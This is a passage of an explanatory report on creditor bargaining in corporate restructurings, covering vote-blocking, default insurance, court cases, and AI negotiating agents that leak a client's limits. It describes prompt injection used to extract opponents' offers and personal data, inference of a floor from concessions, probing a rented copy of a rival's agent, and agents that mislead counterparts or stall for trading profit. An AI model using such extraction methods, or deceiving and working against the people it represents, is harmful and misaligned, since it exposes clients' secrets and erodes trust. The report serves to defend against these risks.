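The fund would normally lose money by using its veto. Its claims would bring in 23.4 at 70 cents but only 13.4 in a liquidation, which is less than it paid. So a fund that owns nothing else is probably bluffing if it threatens to close the firm, and A and B can bargain with it much as they would have bargained with C.

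Default insurance can reverse this. It pays its holder if a debtor fails, even if the holder owns none of the debt. Suppose the fund's contract pays 60 cents per dollar insured if the firm is liquidated, which is what creditors would lose, and nothing if the firm restructures.

| Amount insured | Fund receives if restructured | Fund receives if liquidated | Fund prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.4 | 13.4 | Restructuring |
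| 10 | 23.4 | 19.4 | Restructuring |
| 16.7 | 23.4 | 23.4 | Neither |
| 20 | 23.4 | 25.4 | Liquidation |
| 40 | 23.4 | 37.4 | Liquidation |

These figures exclude what the fund paid for the claims and the insurance. A restructuring is worth 30 cents more per dollar of claims than a liquidation, or 10 in all, and the insurance pays 60 cents per dollar insured. So the fund prefers liquidation once the insured amount passes 10/0.6, or about 16.7.

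That is only half of its claims, so a fund can be indifferent to whether the firm survives while holding what sounds like a prudent amount of insurance. If court costs reduce the restructured value to 60 cents, as C's adviser expected, the tipping point falls to 11.1, or a third of its claims.

With 20 insured, the fund gains 2 from a liquidation that costs A and B 20, so they would gladly pay it another 3 to vote yes. Such a deal is possible until the insured amount reaches 50, when the payout of 30 equals the whole surplus from keeping the firm alive. But A and B won't think to make the offer unless they know about the insurance. If they don't know, their agents will probably conclude that the fund is greedy.

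Ordinary insurance on American corporate debt pays out when the company files for bankruptcy, so it has already paid by the time creditors vote on a Chapter 11 plan. The creditor in the example must therefore hold a less common contract that pays only on liquidation. A creditor with ordinary insurance would do harm earlier, by blocking an out-of-court restructuring before the company files.

A and B can defend themselves there by going ahead without the fund and paying its 33.4 in full, which leaves 55 cents on the dollar for everyone else. Full payment beats liquidation by 60 cents per dollar of claims, and the insurance pays the same amount per dollar insured, so the fund would do better in liquidation only if it had insured more than 33.4. Creditors who gain from the debtor's failure even when the alternative is full payment are net-short in the strictest sense. The defence fails if A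 and B have set a minimum participation threshold above 66.6%, perhaps to stop C from holding out, because the fund could then block the deal by not signing.

### When a court will ignore the vote

*In re DBSD North America, Incorporated* (2011), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, involved a claims buyer that wanted the company itself. DBSD was building a mobile network that used satellites. It filed for Chapter 11 in May 2009 with $813 million of liabilities, little or no revenue and some valuable rights to radio spectrum. DISH, the satellite television company, was not a creditor at the time, but it owned a large stake in one of DBSD's direct competitors.

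Shortly after DBSD filed the disclosure for its plan, DISH bought all $40 million of the most senior debt at full face value. The sellers agreed to file objections to the plan that DISH could adopt once the sale closed, so DISH could influence the case before it owned the debt. DISH also bought $111 million of the about $740 million in debt that ranked next. That was too little to block that class from accepting the plan, partly because DISH wouldn't buy from creditors who had already agreed to support it.

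DISH then voted no, proposed its own transaction with DBSD and asked permission to file a competing plan. Its internal documents described a chance to "obtain a blocking position" and "control the bankruptcy process for this potentially strategic asset".

Section 1126(e) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a court "designate", or disregard, a creditor's vote that was not cast in good faith. The Code doesn't define good faith. Congress first wrote the rule in 1938, after a 1936 case in which the hotelier Conrad Hilton and his partners bought claims on a Texas company to block a plan that would have leased its hotel to somebody else. The appeals court had counted their votes because it saw no authority to look into creditors' motives.

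The Second Circuit upheld the decision to disregard DISH's vote. DISH had bought votes to use as levers for acquiring the spectrum, it reasoned, rather than to protect the value of its claim. The judges relied on DISH's admissions in court, its position as a competitor, its attempt to propose its own plan and especially the internal documents. They gave less weight to the price, because there can be good reasons to pay full face value for well-secured debt. With DISH's vote gone its class had no votes left, so the bankruptcy court could ignore the whole class. (The plan still failed on appeal, because it gave shares to DBSD's old owner while Sprint, which ranked higher, went short.)

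The decision leaves claim buyers a lot of freedom. Courts are meant to disqualify votes only rarely, and whoever asks them to do so has to prove bad faith. Buying claims to defeat a plan is not bad faith in itself, and neither is selfishness. The Second Circuit noted that most creditors have some interest beyond the claim. A supplier may vote to keep a customer, as C might, and a secured lender may want a liquidation to lend the money elsewhere at a better rate. The judges declined to say whether those motives are acceptable, but observed that if any ulterior motive were enough to disqualify a vote, few votes might survive.

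If the fund in the example thinks its claims are worth more than 70 cents, A and B are unlikely to get its vote removed. If it belongs to a competitor that wants the firm's factory, they have a good case. Default insurance is less clear. The court described the forbidden motive as "an interest other than an interest as a creditor", which seems to fit someone who profits if the firm fails. But the case did not involve insurance, and many lenders insure part of a loan for routine reasons. The court also left open what happens when an existing creditor votes with strategic aims, which would be B's position if it bought insurance partway through the talks.

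The side payment that A and B might offer an insured fund raises a separate legal problem, because courts can also disregard the vote of a creditor who casts it in the hope of being paid more than its proportionate share. If the fund asks for 3 extra to change its vote, that request may give A and B the evidence they need to have the vote disregarded.

### Buying a lawsuit

Some funds now buy into a company after a liability management exercise has closed and then sue to undo it, according to a restructuring lawyer quoted in Alternative Credit Investor's *Creditor-on-creditor violence heats up as lenders weaponise co-ops*. The potential gain may explain why. Lenders who lost out in these deals recovered an average of 14 cents on the dollar, while senior lenders to companies that went bankrupt without such a deal recovered 57, according to Moody's figures in the same article. If a lawsuit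 had a one-in-four chance of raising the recovery on a loan from 14 cents to 57, the loan would be worth about 25 cents before legal fees. This is only an illustration, because the two averages come from different companies.

Trinseo, a plastics maker, is the main current example. Deals in 2023 and 2025 put a favoured group of lenders ahead of those who had lent to its operating companies. When Trinseo filed for Chapter 11 in May 2026, some of the lenders left behind sued the company and members of the favoured group, including Apollo and Oaktree. Bloomberg Government's *Trinseo Lenders Sue Apollo, Oaktree Over Liability Deals* (2026) reported that the suing lenders complained the plan would give them "virtually nothing". CastleKnight, an investment manager, led the suing lenders. Its funds held about $271.8 million of the operating-company loans, while the other suing lenders held $21.9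 million combined, according to Octus, a credit research firm.

In July, Trinseo asked Judge Christopher Lopez to disregard CastleKnight's vote. It argued that CastleKnight had bought the loans after the deals, with full notice of their terms, to extract a payment for dropping its opposition. Eckhardt sets out the rest of the argument in *Court Opinion Review*. CastleKnight had built up a large holding of Trinseo's shares by April 2025, which would be odd if it believed the company was already insolvent. It had also bought notes created by the transactions it was attacking. According to Trinseo, CastleKnight turned against the deals only in February 2026, when it learned that the operating-company loans would probably recover about 10 cents on the dollar.

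Eckhardt finds none of this persuasive. A creditor took one position, saw that it wouldn't pay, and took another, as creditors do. If a creditor can lose its vote for that, the senior lenders who support the motion could lose theirs in the next case.

CastleKnight's lawyer made a similar argument at the end of the trial in August, which Bakos (2026) reported in detail in *From the Courtroom*. The lawyer said CastleKnight had bought the loans because it expected to recover more than it paid, and had voted against a plan that offered it very little. CastleKnight already belonged to a group with well over a third of the loans when its own share passed a third, and it kept buying afterwards, which the lawyer presented as evidence that it was not scheming to acquire a veto. Eckhardt noted in a later column that the judge asked Trinseo's lawyers whether building a blocking position was now the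 "new standard" for losing a vote.

CastleKnight might not have a veto anyway. Its group holds about 41% of the $716 million that outside lenders are owed, but the plan puts those loans in the same class as $1.5 billion that one part of Trinseo owes another, a claim whose economic benefit goes largely to the senior lenders. If that claim can vote, the group's share drops to about 13%. The senior lenders had also been buying debt, and CastleKnight's side produced messages in which those lenders discussed how buying Trinseo's revolving credit facility could help them "control plan confirmation". Trinseo described that purchase as a creditor protecting an existing investment. The wording of the messages is uncomfortably close to DISH's, and section 1126(e) applies to votes for a plan as well as votes against it.

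About $204 million of the loans CastleKnight bought came from lenders who had agreed not to challenge the deals. Trinseo says a buyer takes over its seller's promises, while CastleKnight says it bought the loans free of those promises. Anyone who lets an agent buy claims should have it read what the previous owner signed.

Judge Lopez took the case under advisement on 19 August, and no ruling on the votes seems to have been reported by early December. According to 9fin, a debt-market news service, he had earlier let three of the group's four claims go to trial, so the lawsuit was more than a nuisance.

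Whether such buyers help other creditors depends on what they are fighting over. If a buyer proves that the firm in the example is worth 80 instead of 70, A and B gain too. A buyer that merely refuses to sign until someone pays it adds nothing to the 70. If a buyer undoes an unfair deal, the other excluded lenders gain and the favoured ones lose. These challenges sometimes succeed. In July 2026 Judge Lopez ruled for lenders whom the mattress maker Serta Simmons had left out of a 2020 deal. Another lawyer in the Alternative Credit Investor article says that excluded lenders who push back with a strategy and good counsel tend to recover more than those who accept the terms they are given. That is a practitioner's impression, and lenders with strong cases are presumably the most likely to push back.

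### When the negotiator can also trade

No publicly known AI agent has bargained over a restructuring while trading claims against the debtor. But people have done both for years, and automation would make several of their methods quicker and cheaper.

One reason to bid for a claim is to find out what its holder will accept. Creditor A's agent could send creditor C offers of 38, 41 and 44 cents on the dollar through different intermediaries. If C's agent rejects the first two within seconds and asks for a day to consider the third, A has learned roughly the lowest price C would accept, without spending anything. C's agent can guard against this by passing every bid for the claim to C's owner and replying to all of them in the same words after the same delay.

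An agent that can buy claims also has a reason to stall. Suppose A's agent spends a week quibbling over drafts, C gets nervous, and the price of C's claim drops from 45 cents to 40. A buys it for 8 instead of 9, saving 1. A now owns 65% of the debt, so each 1 that the firm loses in value costs A 0.65. A therefore profits from the delay as long as it costs the firm less than about 1.5. An agent whose goal counts trading profits along with the recovery on A's claim has this incentive without being told to stall.

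Splitting purchases is another old method, because a class votes by number as well as by amount. In the example, a fund could buy only C's claim of 20, for 9, and divide it between two subsidiaries. If A and B vote yes and the subsidiaries vote no, the vote ties two to two and the plan fails. The fund would then have paid 9 for a veto instead of 15.

A court might well treat the two subsidiaries as one voter. A similar dispute arose in 2026, with DISH's corporate family now on the debtor's side. An affiliate held an $8.8 billion claim on DISH Wireless, which had dropped its plan for a national phone network and owed billions to the owners of its cell towers. Eckhardt explains that the affiliate's own vote probably wouldn't have counted, because the law excludes insiders. Just before the bankruptcy filing, the affiliate moved the claim to a trust for more than 1,200 noteholders of a sister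 company. If each noteholder could vote, they would far outnumber the tower owners. The tower owners argued that a trust is one creditor with one vote. The judge had not ruled by late August. Such disputes may become more common, because an agent can easily form and manage dozens of small buyers.

The most serious danger is that the agent's interest changes while it negotiates. CastleKnight's alleged move from shares to notes to loans took a year or more, so other creditors could have noticed it, but an AI agent could make the same switch between two drafts.

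The fund discussed earlier has 33.4 of claims and a veto. Suppose insurers put the chance of liquidation at one in five and charge 12 cents for each dollar insured. The fund's agent could support the restructuring and make a profit of about 8.4, or it could buy insurance on 40 for 4.8, vote no and make about 17.5. The more profitable option destroys a firm the agent could have saved, and the calculation is no harder than the one that leads C's agent to hold out. Insurers would raise their prices if they expected this, and some versions might well be illegal, but an agent with a trading account and an instruction to maximise the fund's profit may not weigh either point properly.

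Bad faith would also be hard to prove afterwards. DISH lost largely because someone had written its strategy down in a slide presentation. If an agent arrives at the same strategy by comparing expected profits, its principal may never have written that it wanted a blocking position. Courts would then have to decide whether the principal's instruction, the agent's reasoning or the pattern of trades shows the motive, and no court has ruled on this yet. A firm that gives one agent both powers should assume that a judge will eventually read the agent's logs.

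### What to ask, and how often

Bankruptcy Rule 2019 requires creditors who act together in a Chapter 11 case to file a sworn statement of what each of them holds, including derivatives such as default insurance. CastleKnight's holdings became public through such a statement. But the rule doesn't apply to a workout, or to a creditor acting alone, so the fund in the example could keep its insurance secret. The statement usually doesn't give the price the creditor paid. A group has to update it only when its holdings have changed materially and it takes a new position in court or asks for votes, which leaves an agent plenty of time to trade between updates. Six weeks after the first statement, Trinseo was still trying to find out more about CastleKnight's trading, according to the headline of *Trinseo seeks intel on CastleKnight trading in shadow of excluded lender group* (Sheikh, 2026).

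Creditors can fill some of these gaps by contract. As a condition of joining the talks, each one would answer a few questions:

- Counting everything you and your affiliates own, would you be better off if the firm restructured on equal terms or if it failed?
- Has anyone else agreed to buy your claim, or gained the right to direct your vote?
- Do you compete with the firm, or want to acquire any of its assets?
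- Did a previous owner of your claim promise to support the deal or give up any right to challenge it?

The first question needs only a one-word answer, so an honest fund reveals very little about its holdings. The question has to cover everything the creditor owns. Trinseo's lawyer, arguing that CastleKnight couldn't separate its role as a lender from its role as a noteholder, told the judge that there was "only one CastleKnight". A person who can see all of the principal's positions should sign the answers, because the negotiating agent may not know what another desk bought that morning.

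Answers can become outdated, so creditors should update them before each vote and on the same day as any trade that changes them. The contract can suspend the consent rights of a creditor who refuses to answer or lies. In Chapter 11, a false answer would be useful evidence for a motion to disregard that creditor's vote. These measures won't stop a determined liar, but creditors will no longer be able to claim that nobody asked them.

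The principal's own safeguard is to keep trading separate from negotiation. The agent that negotiates should have no trading account, and its goal should be recovery on the claim rather than profit across the whole portfolio. A person should approve any trade in the debtor's claims, shares or insurance during the talks. The trading desk also shouldn't see the negotiating file, which may contain confidential information that the firm can't lawfully trade on. Hedge funds will dislike this separation because some of them make their money by combining the two. A fund that insists on doing both can at least tell the other creditors.

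A and B can also make it harder for the fund to build a veto. If B signs an agreement to support the plan that also binds anyone who buys B's claim, the fund can use only C's 20 to block the plan, which is well short of a third. DISH faced this obstacle in 2009. B has to sign before the fund calls.

Some problem buyers will get past the checks, but the signs are fairly concrete. A new holder may stop buying at 34%, or several small buyers may appear in the same week with the same lawyer. A creditor may turn down offers worth more than it could expect in a liquidation, or ask for a lease or a licence when everyone else is asking for cash. When A and B see signs like these, they can ask the buyer what payment it would accept for its claim. A buyer that wants more money will name a figure. If it won't accept even 100 cents on the dollar, A and B should ask what else it owns.

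## Keeping a creditor's limits and holdings secret

A creditor can answer those questions honestly and still keep a lot private. The fund can say that it would do better in a restructuring without revealing that it paid 45 cents on the dollar for its claims. If A and B knew the price, they would probably offer the fund 55 cents and expect it to be satisfied.

### What a leak costs

C's walk-away point is 9. Anyone with the firm's accounts can estimate part of this by working out that C would get 8 in a liquidation. But A can't see how C's owner rates the chances of each outcome, or how badly C needs the money. So the facts most worth guarding may not look like a price limit. They include the March payroll, the owner's wish to keep the firm as a customer, and any other stake C has in the outcome.

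Suppose A learns that C expects a liquidation if the talks fail and would take anything above 8. A can then offer 8.1 instead of 14. C loses 5.9, and if A and B divide that in proportion to their claims, A gains about 3.3. If A learns only about the payroll, it can stall until the last week of February and then offer cash. If missing the payroll would put C out of business, C might then accept even less than 8.

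Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, cites game theory showing that a better-informed party can take almost the whole surplus by offering its opponent slightly more than the opponent's fallback. He expects large businesses to be better informed.

### What agents give away in conversation

An agent can most easily give away a secret by stating it. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 1,435 scenarios such as refunds, hospital bills and rental deposits. Each agent had a limit that its client would not go past. Every model negotiated against a script that followed the same rules.

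The agents revealed their client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one of the models were better at obeying the limit than at hiding it. In one case, an agent asked an internet provider for a $165 credit but threatened in the same message to complain if the client got less than $145, and the provider paid $145.

Liu also measured the effect of such a sentence. A carefully written rule-based agent captured 70% of the available surplus, but adding one sentence that stated its limit cut this to zero. The loss was total because the opposing script was designed to offer exactly the limit once it was disclosed, and then keep that offer unchanged. This is a worst case, although a person who knew C's limit could easily do the same.

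Group negotiations are closer to what C's agent would face. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) set up 200 tasks in which three to seven agents had to agree unanimously. Each agent had private facts that bore directly on the task, so it couldn't ignore them. The table gives the share of these facts that the agents leaked, wholly or partly.

| Model | No instruction about secrecy | Told what to keep secret |
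|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

Telling the agents what to keep secret reduced leaks by only 4 to 10 percentage points. Most leaks were hints rather than full disclosures, but a hint can be enough to reveal a secret. For example, if C's agent remarks that timing matters a great deal this quarter, A can guess what the agent is withholding.

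An opponent can also obtain private information by asking for it. In *ConVerse*, a benchmark by Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025), an outside agent tried to extract private information from a personal assistant by giving plausible reasons for wanting it. Across travel, property and insurance tasks, it succeeded in 38% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 73% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 85% against GPT-5. The two models that leaked more also did the planning work better. Facts relevant to the task leaked most. In the insurance and property tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed more than 90% of the details that were useful for the task but that it should have shared only in general terms.

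That is a problem for C, because nearly everything sensitive about a creditor is relevant to a restructuring. To schedule the payments, for example, A's agent could reasonably ask when C needs its money.

The models in the last two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well leak less. The best model in Liu's test revealed its limit only 2% of the time. But nobody has published leak rates for agents bargaining over a debtor's assets, so C's owner would have to measure them.

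### Working out a floor from three offers

An agent that never mentions its floor can still reveal it by the way it makes concessions. Suppose C's agent asks for 100 cents on the dollar, then 94, then 88.6. The first drop is 6 and the second is 5.4, which is 0.9 times the first. If every drop is 0.9 times the one before, the total fall will be

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60

and the agent is heading for a floor of 40 cents, or 8.

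With each new demand, the agent has closed a tenth of the gap between its previous demand and its floor. A doesn't know the fraction or the floor, but can work out both from two drops. In general, if the first demand is *a*, the first drop is *d* and each drop is *r* times the last, the floor is *a* − *d*/(1 − *r*). A can check the answer by predicting the next demand, which should be about 83.7.

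Some scripted negotiators work like this, including Liu's opponent, which conceded a fixed fraction of the gap to its limit after each rejection. Language models are less regular, and the calculation is very sensitive to small changes. If the third demand had been 88.9 instead of 88.6, *r* would be 0.85 and A would put the floor at 60 cents, which is 20 cents higher.

So a little randomness hides a lot, at least over a few rounds. But in a long negotiation, A can average out the noise, and A and B can compare what C's agent asked each of them for.

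Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, tested whether an agent's offers reveal its private limit, using 3,000 simulated two-party negotiations. Prediction software trained on past offers estimated the limit to within 5% of the possible range about 82% to 83% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When the agent added random noise to its offers, mostly in the early rounds, accuracy fell to between 33% and 40%. However, the share of negotiations ending in a deal also fell, from 97% to 90%, and negotiations took about 1.4 times as long. The agent without noise always reached its limit by the last round, which made that limit unusually easy to predict.

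If those rates held for C, it would gain more from the noise than it lost. A's chance of working out the 9 would fall by about 45 percentage points. Because that discovery could cost C as much as 5, the noise would save C up to 2.3 on average, while the extra failed deals would cost it about 0.3. The same failures could also cost A and B up to 1.6 between them.

A's agent may well try to make this inference without special software. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another negotiation benchmark, instructs its buyer agents to infer the seller's hidden characteristics, including its price limit, from price moves and language.

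### Tricking an agent into telling

Prompt injection extracts a secret by disguising a request for it as an instruction. The best-known demonstration comes from the MIT-led tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations, held online in February 2025. According to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, entrants wrote instructions for an agent and practised by having it negotiate over a used lamp. Their final agents then negotiated with each other over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

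In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues scored AI agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the value they created jointly and how their counterparts rated the experience. Warm agents generally did better. Dominant agents gained more from the deals they made, but MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one openly ruthless agent that struggled because other agents kept walking away.

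The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection. Once opposing agents had revealed the offers they were prepared to make, it challenged any less favourable proposal. Its author reported working for a company that sells negotiating AI to major corporations.

Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of entries, which lowered its overall score. That penalty would matter less in a restructuring, because A may never deal with C again. A large fund and a bank have some reason to behave well, since they will meet again in the next case.

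The overall winner reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. Before each one, it wrote out an analysis of its goals, limits and likely concessions. Its instructions included technical safeguards to stop counterparts from obtaining that analysis. Good preparation should be paired with such safeguards because it gives an agent more to leak.

Vaccaro and colleagues ran the competition on one model, and models have changed a lot since, but the trick still works. In Liu's 2026 test, agents that received an instruction planted in the opponent's message followed it in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Planted instructions did more damage than false deadlines, invented legal limits or any other pressure that relied only on words. One agent disclosed its client's passport number and home address to satisfy a compliance check the opponent had made up.

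C's agent would also read draft agreements, valuation reports and spreadsheets, any of which could contain planted text. A person skimming a 200-page draft could easily miss it.

### When one provider serves both sides

One negotiating agent may consist of several programs, with one reading documents, another valuing offers and a third writing messages. These programs pass information to each other and often share a memory. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found that privacy risk in such systems depends heavily on these internal channels, which checks on the final output usually miss. If C's adviser also works for B and runs both cases through one system, C's payroll problem could appear in a briefing for B's agent without appearing in any message between the two creditors.

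The same AI company may also serve both sides. When Luminance showed its software negotiating a contract for two parties, Eidenmüller said it was in essence negotiating with itself. A law firm normally could not negotiate for both A and C. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may act for one client directly against another only if the lawyer reasonably believes that both will get competent representation and both give informed written consent. Even with consent, the lawyer can't represent both when one is asserting a claim against the other in the same court case. One lawyer's conflict generally extends to the whole firm, because colleagues share knowledge and income.

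These rules don't cover a software company that sells the same model to A and C, and such a company is only partly comparable to a law firm. Two copies of a model with separate files have less access to information about each other's clients than two lawyers in the same office, provided the company doesn't store and reuse the conversations. This makes the company more like a telephone network that carries both sides' calls. A specialist vendor is much closer to a law firm if it writes both creditors' instructions, sees both walk-away points and adjusts its agents based on the results. C's owner should ask such a vendor who else it acts for in the case, as any client would ask a lawyer.

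In another respect, C is worse off than if A had hired C's law firm, because A can rent a copy of C's negotiator and practise on it, which it couldn't do with an opposing lawyer. A could give the copy invented files with floors of 8, 9, 10 and so on, send it the offers A has already made to C, and see which file produces replies most like C's. This could work even if the provider leaks nothing, although C can make it harder by giving its agent instructions that A is unlikely to guess. The attack is still hypothetical for creditors' agents.

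An agent may be less loyal than a lawyer, who has to put the client first, because a model's developer decides in training how all of its agents treat one another. Anthropic is working on norms for models that negotiate against each other, including how suspicious they should be and how often they should consult their users, according to ifeng's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times. In September 2026 the company had agents trade books for its employees. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their owners had ranked lower so that every agent could get one. C's owner would want to know about this tendency before the agent gave up several million dollars in the same way.

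Lawyers can lose a case or their licence for breaking conflict rules, but a provider's duties come mostly from its contract. C's owner should therefore get the provider to promise not to train on the transcripts or keep them longer than necessary, and to list who can read them. A promise to reveal which other creditors use the service will be harder to get, because the provider often won't know who is opposing whom and owes those customers confidentiality too.

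### From the talks to the trading desk

Unlike C, A might trade in the firm's debt. When a creditor learns something in confidence and then trades, the leak can harm more than its bargaining power. The standard cautionary example is Washington Mutual. In 2008, regulators seized its bank subsidiary in the largest bank failure in American history and sold it to JPMorgan Chase. The parent company filed for Chapter 11 and began a long dispute with JPMorgan and the regulators over who owned what.

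A group of hedge funds had bought enough of the parent's debt to block parts of its plan, which got them a place in the settlement talks, according to the Hedge Fund Law Report. A protocol barred the funds from trading until the company made public disclosures that were supposed to free them to trade. After the disclosures, some of the funds bought or sold the company's debt. But the disclosures had left out that talks were continuing and what terms the parties had proposed, according to an account on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary.

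The committee representing shareholders, who expected to get nothing, accused the funds of insider trading. *Bankruptcy Court Decision May Impact Claims Trading and Plan Negotiation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011) describes how the committee obtained evidence from the funds and based its objection to the plan on it. In September 2011 Judge Mary Walrath rejected the plan and let the committee seek equitable disallowance, in which a court cancels a creditor's claim because of the creditor's misconduct. Jones Day (2011) noted that some courts think this remedy no longer exists.

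Cleary Gottlieb noted that the judge decided only whether the committee could bring its case and did not find that anyone had traded illegally. The opinion still alarmed funds. Stevens & Lee's *WaMu Plan Denied Confirmation for Second Time Amidst Insider Trading Allegations* concluded that knowing about confidential talks might be enough to make a trade unlawful, even if the creditor had followed the agreed protocol.

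The funds denied wrongdoing and settled with the shareholders, and the accusations never went to trial. The company then asked Judge Walrath to erase the insider-trading part of her ruling, saying this was crucial to getting out of bankruptcy. She said she was "inclined to consider it", according to American Banker's *Washington Mutual Judge to Rethink Insider Trading Ruling*. She vacated that part in February 2012. The vacated part therefore has little force as a precedent, but the plan's rejection had delayed the distribution of about $7 billion.

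Another commentary on Mondaq concluded that creditors should stop trading during negotiations or wall off their traders from the negotiators. That separation is harder to maintain when software does both jobs. A human trader has to ask a colleague how the talks are going, but two agents with a shared memory may exchange that information without anyone deciding that they should. Traders can infer that something is happening even from a message that temporarily forbids trading in the firm's debt. Suspending trading from the first meeting until the deal is public is safer, although the fund then can't sell if the talks go badly. Separate systems with complete access logs also give an honest fund a record of exactly who saw what, which the Washington Mutual funds would have liked to have.

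### Telling the other side on purpose

Total secrecy is a poor strategy too. Suppose the plan pays every creditor 70 cents on the dollar in three-year notes. A thinks C's notes are worth the full 14, but C needs cash and values them at only 11. If A buys them for 12.5, each gains 1.5. They can find this trade only if somebody knows that C prefers cash.

C's agent could say that C would accept a modest discount for payment in cash, without mentioning the date or the payroll. Gomaa and colleagues call this abstraction, and it seems to be what models are worst at. Models tend to either share the whole detail or withhold something useful.

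Evidence that the other side can check is usually worth sharing. In Liu's scenarios, the opponent often paid more after seeing the right document. Simple scripted agents that never shared evidence or escalated the dispute succeeded in at most 15% of cases, compared with 92% for a careful agent that did both. For C, the useful documents would be its invoices and proof of any legal priority they have.

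Some of what agents disclose about their limits is false or misleading. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over groceries and other cheap goods, and sometimes told one side the other's true limit. The better-informed agents scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for what they said about their own limits, on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full candour). They mostly misled without quite lying, and their counterparts were slightly too trusting.

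The same experiment produced the best evidence that leaks may do less harm than theory predicts, because the side that knew the other's limit did worse. When sellers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the buyer's limit, they got 29% of the surplus and the uninformed buyers got 70%. The uninformed agents opened with extreme offers, often beyond what the other side could accept, while the informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more.

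C shouldn't rely on this. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its profit as a buyer. When told the seller's limit, the model moved the price in its own favour by about 45% of the surplus. Training for profit also made the agents less honest. A large fund could afford such training but may not need it, because a person at the fund who sees the number 9 can offer 9.1 and wait.

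C's agent could also falsely claim that its floor is 12. C gains if A and B believe the claim and can afford 12, but if they will pay at most 11, the lie prevents a deal that would have suited everyone. American conduct rules for lawyers ordinarily treat a statement about what a client will accept as bargaining talk rather than a statement of fact. They don't extend this treatment to a false statement about C's holdings or a rival bid, which could be fraud. Since models may mislead without being asked to, the simplest instruction is to state no floor, true or false.

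Selective disclosure is harder to spot. A's agent might send C a valuation of 60 for the restructured firm and withhold another of 75. C's agent should ask what other valuations exist and how recent they are, and disregard any figure it isn't allowed to check.

### Safeguards and what they cost

If C's owner tells the agent to refuse anything below 9, the agent knows that limit and can reveal it in one careless sentence. The owner can instead tell the agent to accept equal treatment, which is 14, and forward every lower offer. A separate program holds the 9, compares each forwarded offer with it, and reports the result to the owner. The only threshold the agent knows is then 14, and leaking it does little harm because A can already calculate what equal treatment would be.

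This slows the negotiation, because C's owner has to deal with every offer below 14. The agent also can't plan its concessions around a floor it doesn't know. The separate program can leak the floor if the agent is allowed to question it, since eight yes-or-no answers are enough to find a floor between 0 and 20 to the nearest 0.1. The program should therefore check only real offers from the other side, and the agent should give A the same reply after the same delay whatever the result.

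C's owner can also set the agent's demands in advance so that they converge on a harmless figure. If the agent demands 100, 97 and then 94.3 cents, the drops are 3 and 2.7, and the calculation that exposed a floor of 40 now gives 100 − 3/(1 − 0.9) = 70 cents, which is equal treatment. A learns nothing about C's floor, and no one has lied. But if A and B really won't pay 14, the agent will get stuck and the owner will have to step in.

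A filter on outgoing messages can catch the payroll date or a sentence that states a limit, but it will miss most hints and can't detect a pattern in the offers. Liu found that software that blocks unauthorised deals stopped nearly all of them but did nothing to prevent disclosure. Stricter instructions can make an agent too cautious to be useful. Liu tried a set of prompts meant to make agents more loyal on only one model. Breaches fell, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell, from 59% to 26%.

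The best protection against planted instructions is to keep a creditor's secrets away from any program that reads the other side's documents. One program, with no access to C's file, can read A's draft and fill in a form with the amount, the payment dates and the conditions. The negotiating agent receives only the form. The form omits detail and may have no place for an unusual clause, so a lawyer still has to read the draft before C signs.

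A creditor doesn't have to tell its agent every secret. C's agent can ask for early payment without knowing about the payroll. If C's owner thinks the information could lead to a better deal, telling a mediator in confidence is safer than trusting the agent to reveal only the right part.

### A leak test to run first

C's owner can test for leaks before the talks begin, using invented facts. The tester writes two versions of C's file that differ only in the walk-away point, which is 9 in one and 12 in the other. The agent then negotiates 40 times against another agent playing A, and a coin toss decides which file it gets each time. Afterwards, someone who hasn't seen the files reads each transcript and guesses which file the agent had.

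Guessing would give about 20 correct answers. The chance of getting 27 or more right by luck is about one in fifty, so a score that high means the agent is almost certainly leaking. This test catches hints and patterns in the offers as well as plain statements, and the tester can repeat it with the payroll date or any other secret. If the owner has moved the floor into a separate program, the test should include that program and its delays.

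The agent playing A should ask plausible questions about timing, invent deadlines and plant instructions in the documents it sends. The owner can also put an unusual figure in C's file, such as a bank balance of $412,637, and then search for it in every message, shared memory and report the system produced. A good result holds only for the version tested, so the owner should repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model.

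During the real talks, a leak shows up mainly in how A behaves. A's offers may drop from around 12 to just above 9 and stay there, though nothing has changed at the firm. A's agent may stop asking questions it used to ask, or propose a signing date two days before C's payroll is due. None of this proves a leak, since A may have guessed well. Either way, C's best response is to make the information out of date. If C's owner can borrow enough to cover March, knowing about the payroll no longer helps A, and C's agent can go back to asking for 14.

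## Separating lawful cooperation between creditors from collusion between their agents

Creditors A and B could work out the least C would accept faster by comparing what C's agent has asked each of them for, and usually no law stops them. The law often expects creditors to act together. Chapter 11 puts them on committees and binds them by vote, and a workout can't make much progress until someone has organised the lenders. So a log showing that the agents for A and B exchanged forty messages is weak evidence of collusion. A judge would need to know what the agents agreed, whether A and B had authorised it, and whether anyone who lost money because of it believed the two agents were competing.

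### What a cooperation agreement does

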